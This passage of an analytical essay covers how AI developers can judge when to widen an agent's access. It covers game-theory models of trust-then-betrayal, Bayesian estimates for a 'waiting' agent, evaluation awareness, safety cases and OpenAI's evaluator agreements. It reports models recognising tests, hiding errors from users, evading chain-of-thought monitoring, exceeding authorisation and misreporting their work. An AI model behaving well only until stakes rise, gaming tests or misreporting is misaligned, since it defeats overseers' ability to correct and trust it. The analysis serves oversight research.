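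Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Suppose a government relies on an informant who may be loyal or may work for the other side. An enemy would claim to be loyal too, so the government can judge the informant only by whether the information turns out to be true. That gives an enemy a reason to tell the truth while only minor decisions depend on the information. Once a decision is important enough, the enemy gains more by lying, even though the lie ends the relationship. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage intelligence sources, write that in later models, too, trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

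*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through an example in which a board fills the same post five times. One candidate is mediocre but safe. The other is more effective, but the board thinks there is only a one in three chance that this candidate shares its aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it does better to start with the risky one, because even a secret opponent follows the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the job. The opponent defects half the time in the fourth term and always in the fifth. After three terms of perfect service, the board still puts the chance of shared aims at one in three, because a secret opponent would have served just as well.

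### When rising stakes sort partners

The obvious defence is to start small, so that a bad partner's betrayal does little damage. The economist Joel Watson studied when this works, using a model in which two partners set the stakes together and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he finds that in the best outcomes the stakes start low and grow, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can then cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. The speed of separation depends on the rules of the relationship. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the plan for the stakes must also hold up when the partners can renegotiate it, and the types separate more slowly.

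The timing of a bad partner's betrayal depends on how fast the stakes rise and how likely the relationship is to last. Suppose betrayal gains the partner whatever is at stake that month, and there is a 20 per cent chance each month that the relationship ends for some other reason. If the stakes are 1 now and rise by 10 per cent a month, waiting a month gives an expected gain of 0.88, so the partner betrays at once. If the stakes double every month, the expected gain from waiting is 1.6, so the partner waits. Any income from cooperating in the meantime makes waiting more attractive.

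In *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, Baghirov and Giritligil (2021) calculate how much an employer learns at different speeds. The employer can hire an agent for up to three jobs, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent shares its preferences. On about half the jobs, a good agent and a bad one would do the same thing, so the employer learns nothing from those jobs. The table shows what happens when the two would act differently on the first job and the agent does what the employer wants.

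| Stakes over the three jobs | Chance that a bad agent does the first job properly | Employer's confidence in the agent afterwards | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 100% | −0.027 |
| Doubling | 22% | 33% | 0.0024 |
| Tripling | 89% | 11% | 0.0218 |

A negative payoff means that the employer would do better to hire no one. The employer gains most from tripling the stakes, even though one good job then raises its confidence only from 10 to 11 per cent. It gains because bad agents behave well for longer, not because it learns which agents are bad. Baghirov and Giritligil also ran the game with paid participants, and the employers earned more in the versions that started with small stakes than in the one with equal stakes.

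An employer can also hold back too much at the start. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) study a two-round game in which each player can cooperate or defect. If nearly everything is at stake in the second round, a player gives up so little by cooperating in the first that the other player learns almost nothing from it. In an earlier experiment by two of these researchers, players earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. A sandbox trial in which an AI agent has nothing to gain is an extreme case of leaving the stakes for later.

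People may even prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives the example of a manufacturer that advises a retailer on prices. The retailer may secretly want different prices, but it has a reason to follow the advice for a while, because the manufacturer would stop advising it honestly after finding out. The manufacturer benefits from the relationship even if the retailer is only pretending, so it does not want an early test that would expose the retailer. A company that earns money from a well-behaved AI model has a similar reason not to look too hard for hidden aims.

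Starting small is worthwhile in these models partly because the final betrayal causes a limited loss, which the earlier gains can outweigh. If the employer who tripled the stakes could have lost everything in the betrayal, raising them would have been a mistake.

### What a clean trial shows about a waiting agent

Suppose a company is about to test an agent. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent is reliable and fails once in 10,000 tasks, a 30 per cent chance that it is careless and fails once in 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is waiting. A waiting agent never fails at low stakes but will do serious harm when it has enough access.

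The agent then completes 1,000 tasks without a failure. A reliable agent would do this about 90 per cent of the time, a careless one 0.004 per cent, and a waiting one always. Multiplying each figure by the company's starting probability for that type of agent gives 0.543 for the reliable agent, 0.00001 for the careless one and 0.1 for the waiting one. Dividing each result by their total gives the third row of the table.

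| Clean tasks | Reliable | Careless | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 84% | under 0.01% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 0% | 31% |

The trial has ruled out the careless agent. But it has also made the waiting agent more likely, because the waiting agent gains part of the probability that the careless one lost. After 10,000 clean tasks, even the reliable agent has become less likely relative to the waiting one, since it would probably have failed at least once by then. At about 18,000 clean tasks, the two are equally likely. The reliable agent's decline relative to the waiting one depends on the company being right that a reliable agent fails once in 10,000 tasks. If a reliable agent never failed, it would remain six times as likely as the waiting agent, however many clean tasks the trial included.

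After the first 1,000 tasks, the chance of a failure on the next routine task has therefore fallen from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 12,000, but the chance of a failure on the first task where a waiting agent would find betrayal worthwhile has risen from 10 to 16 per cent. If the company applies the rule of three to this record, it gets a sound limit on the failure rate for routine work but no information about high-stakes tasks.

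All of this depends on the starting figure of 10 per cent, which I made up, and a company's own figure may have little more evidence behind it. If the company had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent was waiting, it would end with about 1 in 600. The company cannot learn from the clean tasks which starting figure was right, so the disagreement about AI is largely over what that figure should be and what other evidence could change it.

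### How the argument entered writing on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI system whose aims conflict with people's has good reason to cooperate, because they could otherwise shut it down or retrain it. That reason disappears if the system becomes too strong for people to stop. Bostrom concluded that good behaviour in a sandbox is poor evidence of good aims, since a system with bad aims would also behave well there so that people would let it out.

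John Wentworth made a broader argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He expects people to cope with AI wherever they can learn from their mistakes, so he wants researchers to focus on cases where that isn't possible. A deceptive system is one such case, but others involve no deception. Capability might jump too quickly for anyone to respond, or people might fail to recognise a problem in plain view. People might also train a system on human approval, which rewards it for hiding its faults as well as fixing them.

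In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, imagines a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. It first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so the test does not show what he will do once he commands an army. Developers could try to make a model believe that it has such power, but Soares objects that they would need a theory of how the model thinks to know whether the imitation was close enough. The first real test of that theory would come when the model could betray them.

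Soares compares this to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. He acknowledges a more hopeful side to the comparison, since Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. Evidence from testing an AI system is likewise strongest when people keep the system to tasks close to those they have tested.

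Many writers say that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks what this means. One possible meaning is the first time that an AI system could take power over people if it chose to. People could not recover from a failure at that point, because they could no longer correct the system or use anything they learned from the failure. They might avoid giving any single system that much power, but it is harder to avoid giving it to many systems together. Systems that share the same faults may all fail at once.

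### Separating the claims

These arguments often combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system deceives people about its aims | An agent follows the rules only because engineers are checking | Tests it cannot recognise, and evidence from inside the model |
| Its behaviour changes when new options open | An invoice agent first meets a bank's payment check and splits a payment to avoid it | Trying each new option with a low limit on losses |
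| The first severe failure is irrecoverable | An agent with access to a company's data and all its backups deletes both | Keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach |

The invoice agent has not deceived anyone, because it had never encountered the check and so had no plan to hide. Similarly, the agent that deletes the backups may have made an ordinary mistake.

The objection to learning by experience is strongest when the first severe failure is irrecoverable and the system either deceives people or changes. If people can recover from that failure, a deceptive agent can betray them only once before they know what it is, and they can apply the lesson to the next one. If they can't recover but the system neither deceives nor changes, a careful trial at low stakes gives a fair estimate of the risk, and people can decide whether to accept it. A backup out of the agent's reach is so useful,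 whatever the agent wants, because it can help people recover.

Much of the argument between optimists and pessimists is about the second claim. Soares's concern applies even if Bob isn't plotting from the start, because commanding an army is a different situation from running a town, and Bob himself may not know what he would do with an army.

### Replies from continuity

One reply is that nobody has to leap from low stakes to high stakes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The response accepts that AI systems might take over, but argues that the book is wrong to treat this as nearly certain.

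It proposes a sequence of small steps. Developers first train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, which is still short enough for people to check the work. They then ask these agents to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. Each generation only has to align a system slightly more capable than itself. To check a stronger agent, developers could, for example, have many copies of a weaker agent score a single piece of work, or have the weaker agent set the stronger one forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers.

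Some early agents might already be capable of taking over, but the 2025 response argues that they would have to do so by breaking their instructions on a research task much like the ones in their training. That is a smaller change from training than putting an agent in charge of an autonomous army and telling it to do what it thinks best. The response also cites evidence that training carries over to new situations. Models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming.

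In the comments, one reader argued that the plan assumes, without proving it, that people can trust the first agent with this kind of research. Another pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can check whether a programming agent has changed the tests, but it is much harder to check whether a change it proposes to another AI system will make that system more obedient or merely harder to oversee. The author answered that people only need to align one system not much smarter than themselves, and that later systems can oversee each other.

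Whether this works depends on whether errors accumulate or shrink along the chain. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, and nothing repairs a failure, ten handovers preserve it 60 per cent of the time and 20 preserve it 36 per cent of the time. According to the response, partly aligned systems will instead build better aligned ones. In control theory terms, a would be below 1, so deviations would shrink at each step. I think this is possible but far from established, because nobody has yet measured how alignment changes over a long series of handovers.

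Another reply is that AI capability has grown fairly smoothly. If each model is only a little better than the last, methods that work on one should mostly work on the next, and developers can add whatever they find missing. Pessimists point to human history. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons, because they produce ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI system that did this by its own judgement, in every field, could end up with ideas and options far from anything in its training, even if no developer changed it. Soares calls such a transition the "sharp left turn", and expects a system's abilities to hold up through it better than its good behaviour. The transition could matter even if it took years. Experience with models from before the transition cannot show who is right.

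The reply from smooth growth has a simpler problem. The stakes in Sobel's model can also rise smoothly, but the informant's conduct changes abruptly when a decision becomes important enough to lie about. Smooth growth in capability gives people more time and more chances to check a system, but it does not guarantee that the system's behaviour will change smoothly.

I am more persuaded by the reply that a weak system would be bad at deception. If training tends to produce hidden aims, it should produce them first in models that hide them clumsily, and developers should catch some of those models acting on them. OpenAI's staff did see a model try to act outside its restrictions during limited internal use. Such warnings are valuable as long as developers deal with the cause rather than just training away the cases they can see.

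It is also unclear why present training would produce a model that behaves well while waiting for higher stakes. Developers score models on tasks that mostly end within hours, so training does not reward an aim that a model could achieve only years later. Developers also replace models often. In the monthly example, a model with an 80 per cent chance of being replaced before the next increase in access would gain from waiting only if the stakes rose more than fivefold. However, companies now train models on longer tasks, which reward planning ahead, and a model that expected its successors to share its aims would have less reason to act before it was replaced.

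Together, these replies justify a lower starting probability for the waiting agent. The reduction should be largest for a system whose new tasks resemble its old ones, and smallest for one that suddenly receives powers nobody has tested.

### Whether models know that they are being tested

An agent can wait for high stakes only if it can tell when the stakes are real. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and can measure part of it by counting how often a model's written reasoning shows that it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

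OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information that the user would want. In tests, the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also varied how much the models reasoned about whether they were being tested, and found that models behaved better when they thought they were. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

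Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released that month. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, the model remarked in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

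The 13 per cent and 20.6 per cent figures are not comparable, because the companies used different tests. Newer models have also replaced the ones they studied. Both figures cover only what a model writes down. GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, so a low figure for such a model might mean either that it rarely notices tests or that it rarely mentions them.

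A model that recognises a test is not necessarily being deceptive, since it may say that a scenario looks artificial simply because it does, as a person would. But this awareness makes any test of a model's aims less informative. Suppose the company with the 16 per cent chance of a waiting agent stages an opportunity to betray it, which a reliable agent would always refuse. If a waiting agent would betray the company in half of such tests, passing five of them cuts its probability to 0.6 per cent. If it recognised nine tests in ten and betrayed the company only in those it didn't recognise, five passes would cut the probability only to 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the tests are independent, but an agent that recognises one may recognise them all if the same team built them in the same way.

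Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying records of real work, as OpenAI does with past Codex tasks. But the option that matters most may be one that no realistic test can offer, like Bob's army.

### Evidence other than behaviour

Training records are one source of evidence that a model waiting for higher stakes could not easily manipulate. They show what developers rewarded the model for and whether it was trained on the tests it later passed, in which case passing them is weak evidence. Developers can also run the same tests on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If misbehaviour falls just as evaluation awareness rises, they should suspect that the model has learned to recognise the tests.

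Researchers can also study the model's internals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of doing whatever the programs scoring it would rate highly, even where those ratings were known to be wrong. They asked four teams to find out what was odd about the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

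This is the best sign I know of that such evidence can reveal an aim that behaviour doesn't show, though it comes from a single model in which the researchers had planted the aim. The successful teams were also helped by training data, and an aim that arose by accident might not leave such obvious traces. Soares also worries that anyone who understands a model well enough to align it will first see how to make it more capable. If so, research on internals could shorten the time available to use that research.

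Evidence of this kind can change the probability that an agent is waiting, which more clean tasks cannot do. Suppose a probe of the model's internals would flag a waiting agent 80 per cent of the time and a reliable one 5 per cent of the time. If the probe doesn't flag the agent after the 1,000 clean tasks, the probability that it is waiting falls from 16 to about 4 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is hard to establish. Developers can measure it on models in which they have planted a hidden aim, but they have no known examples of a model that developed one itself and waited.

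## Deciding when to widen access

Suppose there was a 16 per cent probability that a company's agent was waiting for higher stakes before misbehaving, and the company has cut it to 4 per cent. Someone still has to decide whether 4 per cent is low enough for the next level of access, and explain why good behaviour under the present limits should carry over to looser ones. For very simple systems, the question of whether it carries over can be answered mathematically.

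### Widening one step at a time

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a method for tuning a system when people know only a few safe settings to start from. The operator needs a measurable quantity that must stay above a threshold, and a smoothness assumption, which limits how fast that quantity can change between settings. If h is the threshold, L the limit on the rate of change, and l(x) the lowest plausible value at a tested setting x, a new setting x′ counts as safe only if

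l(x) − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h

Suppose a factory wants to run a robot arm faster. The arm swings wider as it speeds up, and the gap between it and a guard rail must never fall below 2 cm. The engineers know that 20 per cent of full speed is safe. They assume that the gap shrinks by at most 0.5 cm for each percentage point of speed, and their measurements may be off by up to 1 cm. At 20 per cent they measure 12 cm, so the true gap is at least 11 cm, which is 9 cm above the threshold. The speed would have to rise by at least 18 percentage points to use up those 9 cm, so they can go to 38 per cent and measure again.

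| Speed | Measured gap | Lowest plausible gap | Fastest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 cm | 11 cm | 38% |
| 38% | 9 cm | 8 cm | 50% |
| 50% | 6 cm | 5 cm | 56% |
| 56% | 4.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 59% |

The steps get shorter as the margin runs out. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate, the engineers will never get past 62 per cent, although the arm is safe up to 66. Cutting the measurement error to 0.2 cm would let them reach about 65. They also cannot jump over a dangerous range, so if the arm is unsafe between 66 and 75 per cent but safe again at 80, they will never discover that 80 is safe.

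The method depends on L being right. Suppose the arm starts to vibrate above 45 per cent, and the gap then shrinks by 2 cm per point. The engineers at 38 per cent follow the rule correctly and move to 50, and the arm hits the rail. If they had assumed 2 cm per point from the start, they would have been safe, but their first step would have reached only 24.5 per cent.

There is no agreed bound on how much worse outcomes can get when an AI system's access is widened by a given amount. Many permissions are either on or off, and settings that look similar can differ in important ways. Raising an invoice agent's payment limit from $9,900 to $10,100 is a 2 per cent change, but it lets the agent make payments that trigger the bank's extra check for the first time. Developers therefore need some other reason to think that the next step cannot go very badly.

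The best substitute is a limit that holds whatever the agent does, such as a bank's cap on daily spending. It bounds the loss even if the agent's behaviour changes abruptly, including when the agent has behaved well only because the stakes were low. Similarity between old and new tasks is a weaker substitute, because people have to judge which similarities matter. Similarity between model versions is weaker still. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, and cancelled the newer model's release because it behaved worse than its predecessor.

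### Making a safety case

When no formula can certify the next step, people have to argue for it. They can do so in a safety case, which according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since the 1960s. A case for the invoice agent at its middle level of access might look like this:

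| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's payments will cost the company at most $5,000 in any one day |
| Argument | The bank refuses anything above that amount, and the agent cannot pay from another account |
| Evidence | The bank's terms, a failed attempt by engineers to exceed the cap, and a list of every account the agent can open |
| Stated limits | Invoices under $500, this bank and this version of the model |

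This case is sound even though the agent sometimes pays twice, because its claim is so modest. The cap alone would allow losses of $110,000 over 22 working days, so managers who care about monthly losses would need to add a claim that someone will notice errors within a day or two, and support it with evidence. Under its stated limits, the case expires as soon as the supplier replaces the model.

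*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The invoice case relies on control measures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability, which they can support by testing for dangerous capabilities, and would need the other arguments as systems became more capable. This has already happened for cyberattacks, since OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra was too weak to do serious damage once it had classified the model as Critical.

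### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

On alignment, developers should find and repair training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. They should also measure how often the model recognises tests and, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, set thresholds that block the run. On containment, they should keep attacking their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the current run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitors should catch as much known misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a priority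 alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

A second team member then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Several vetoes add less protection than they seem to, because executives who read the same document from the same team are likely to miss the same things. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management.

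OpenAI admits that its documentation falls short of a real safety case. It calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft engineer can argue from the known properties of parts to the behaviour of the whole, while an AI developer has to argue about behaviour that may first appear in the run under review. This is the problem of the unknown L again. A dissent report does not solve it, but may show where a safety case has obscured the problem.

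The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. When a model leaves isolation and staff start using it for real work, OpenAI relies on a separate safety review. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the result, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Four claims that could fail

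In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. Each claim needs different evidence, and each would weaken the case for wider access in a different way if it failed.

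To support the claim that training did not reward subversion, Apollo could use training data, the scores of individual attempts, and copies of the model saved at different stages. It could also check that the grading programs give low scores to staged examples of subversion. The claim would fail if there were a pattern of attempts scoring better because the model hid something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The scores could show whether training rewarded this.

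Apollo would have to search deliberately for suspicious attempts, because random sampling would not be enough. If it read 3,000 randomly chosen attempts from a run of 10 million and found no rewarded subversion, then by the rule of three, the run could still contain up to about 10,000 cases. If the claim fails, OpenAI can go back to a copy of the model from before the fault appeared and retrain it. Until then, OpenAI should treat good behaviour by the current model as weak evidence, because the model may have learned both to misbehave and to hide it.

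**Strong tests do not trigger subversion.** The best support for this claim would be that outside testers found no subversion using methods that had already exposed models with deliberately planted faults. One repeatable case of subversion would disprove the claim. Signs that the model recognises the tests would greatly weaken the support for it, though they would not prove it false. If testers find subversion, OpenAI will know one situation that triggers it and can keep the model away from that situation while working on the cause. But OpenAI can no longer justify access by saying that the model is trustworthy.

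**Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Supporting this claim requires nearly complete records and a definition of subversion that Apollo fixes before reading them. When OpenAI tested its long-running model internally, the model got around its restrictions to publish a result that its user had told it to post only on Slack. That could count as subversion, because the model defeated a safeguard, or as overeager work on an assigned task. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim. It should count even if a barrier stopped it, because it would be a reason to keep the barrier rather than trust the model without it. OpenAI would also have to find out why its tests had missed the behaviour.

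**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** To test this, Apollo needs cases where it knows a model was planning something, so that it can count how many the monitors catch. The claim would be false if a model carried out such a plan while its reasoning looked harmless. OpenAI would then have to rely on records of actions and on containment, and keep access narrow enough for those to be sufficient.

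The four claims are not independent protections, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would miss most subversion. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion, and then finds no sign of it in the records. That chance falls to about 1 per cent if its monitors would catch 90 per cent of such models, but only to about 8 per cent if they would catch 20 per cent. Apollo should therefore establish how detectable the reasoning is before it gives much weight to the clean record.

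### Who decides

The company that develops an AI system knows the most about it, but also has the most to lose by not releasing it. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its framework for severe risks, argues that this pressure to release shapes the company's whole culture. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that OpenAI sprints "from one launch to the next" when it should plan as slowly as the operators of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it has done both.

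DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI agent should not be the only approver and auditor of the actions it proposes. People know they can lose their careers if they misuse a new responsibility. An AI system faces no such loss, so the checks on it have to come from elsewhere. The rule applies just as well to developers, since the team that wants a release should not be the only one approving it.

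A board can overrule managers, but it learns about the system mostly from them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders are responsible for approving them, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators can check facts for themselves, but only with the access the developer grants. Of these, only a regulator could compel access and refuse permission against the developer's wishes, as aviation authorities do, though it would need staff who understand the evidence.

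No regulator does this for frontier models in the United States. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. State officials have gone to court instead. ITPro reports that California is suing OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control, and thezvi reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards. A court can order a company to stop, but it usually hears the case after the company has already made the decision at issue.

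OpenAI's embedded evaluators fall between outside testers and auditors. The first agreements, which OpenAI signed on 16 November, differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Subversion, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second study, on monitoring |
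| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four can stop a release. Transluce hopes to study how test results influence release decisions, but only in a further project in early 2027.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements give them much less. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having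 a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This may well deter employees who are worried about a forthcoming release from approaching them.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say, in statements thezvi quotes, that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo itself says that a truly independent assessor needs the same access as an employee, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. In the same article, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives a reason for this. He says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data can show whether its developer trained it to pass.

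The terms have improved since the summer in one respect. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their earlier report, according to Channel NewsAsia. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, and can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a bad finding quietly, but they help only with questions that Apollo was allowed to ask.

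### One model held back and another released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September, the day it published its guidelines. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

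Those faults are serious in a system still being assessed for wider access, because an agent that exceeds its permissions weakens the limits on it, and one that misreports its actions makes the evidence for the next decision unreliable. OpenAI found both faults before release and gave up a new product while competing closely with Anthropic, which is good evidence that its review can stop a launch. The loss was bearable, however, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

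OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes. The company's public reasons were mostly commercial, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional work at a lower price. Its safety reasons appear in the system card, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

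But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The release may still have been reasonable, since the model did not show a general decline in alignment and OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards around it. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra supports the release less than it appears to, because if the new model recognises more tests, the same score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Concerns about honest reporting were one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, and on one aspect of it GPT-6.2 was worse than the model already on sale. An outsider cannot work out from OpenAI's stated reasons how much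 worse GPT-6.2 would have had to be for OpenAI to hold it back too.

### Staged authority in medicine

OpenAI's decision concerned a whole model, but people can instead grant permission for one kind of action at a time. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority for AI in a clinic. At the lowest, the system checks the output of fixed clinical rules against a patient's circumstances and flags discrepancies. At the next, it recommends changes and helps draft messages, which people review. At the highest, it acts on its own in a few clearly defined cases, still under supervision.

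A hospital might use such a system to check prescriptions. If its warnings prove accurate over several months, the hospital lets it suggest a different dose. Much later, the hospital might let it book a routine blood test, while doctors still make every dosage decision. The system then need not lose its authority in one task because it failed in another.

Each promotion still requires using the system's performance on one task to judge how it will do on a different one. Accurate warnings do not show that a suggested dose will be right. Doctors reviewing the suggestions may also rate them too highly, since Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians and patients overrate confident AI answers. A high acceptance rate would therefore be weak evidence that the suggestions are good. The hospital could test the review by inserting a few known errors, with safeguards to keep them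 from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors catch.

The proposal is a design rather than a trial result, so it does not show that staged authority makes patients safer. Its strength is that it gives the people in charge a specific question to answer: what exactly may the system do at this level of evidence? A frontier developer could ask the same question about each tool it connects to a model.

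### How the decision goes wrong

The easiest way to get a safety case approved is to decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose the software company will let its agent change code without review after 400 proposals with no serious fault. An agent that averages one serious fault per 133 proposals would pass about 5 per cent of the time. If the managers are willing to reclassify up to two serious faults as not serious, the same agent would pass 42 per cent of the time. This can happen without anyone lying, and each reclassification may sound reasonable.

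The company can prevent this by writing down the pass mark and what counts as a serious fault before the trial. Someone who does not need the agent for their own work should keep the document and classify doubtful cases. It is a warning sign if the pass mark was set after the results came in.

Standards can also slip when developers compare each model only with the one before. If they let every release misbehave 5 per cent more often than its predecessor, the model ten releases later will misbehave 63 per cent more often than the first. Developers would notice this increase if they also tested each model against a fixed standard.

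Besides granting access too early, a company can make the mistake of failing to take it back. People build their work around an agent's permissions, so they complain the same day those permissions are narrowed, while nobody sees the accident that narrowing prevents. Suppose each widening has a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake. After ten of them, a company that never narrows access has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one mistake still in place. If later reviews found and reversed 80 per cent of the mistakes, that chance would fall to 18 per cent.

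OpenAI narrowed access to its long-running model, then restored it with deliberately strict safeguards. It has since tuned them to interrupt users less, and says this has not weakened them. But staff notice every needless interruption and may never notice when the safeguards fail to interrupt something they should, so there is more pressure to loosen them than to tighten them. A company can counter this pressure by giving every permission an expiry date, so that the agent loses access automatically unless someone justifies it again for the current model, using current evidence.

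## Learning from failures

Narrowing an agent's access after a failure limits the damage from the next one, but people learn little unless they also find out why the agent failed. To learn from a failure, people have to notice it, stop it, find its cause, change the system, check that the change works, and tell others who run similar systems. Outsiders can use the same steps to judge a developer's record.

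### How aviation investigates accidents

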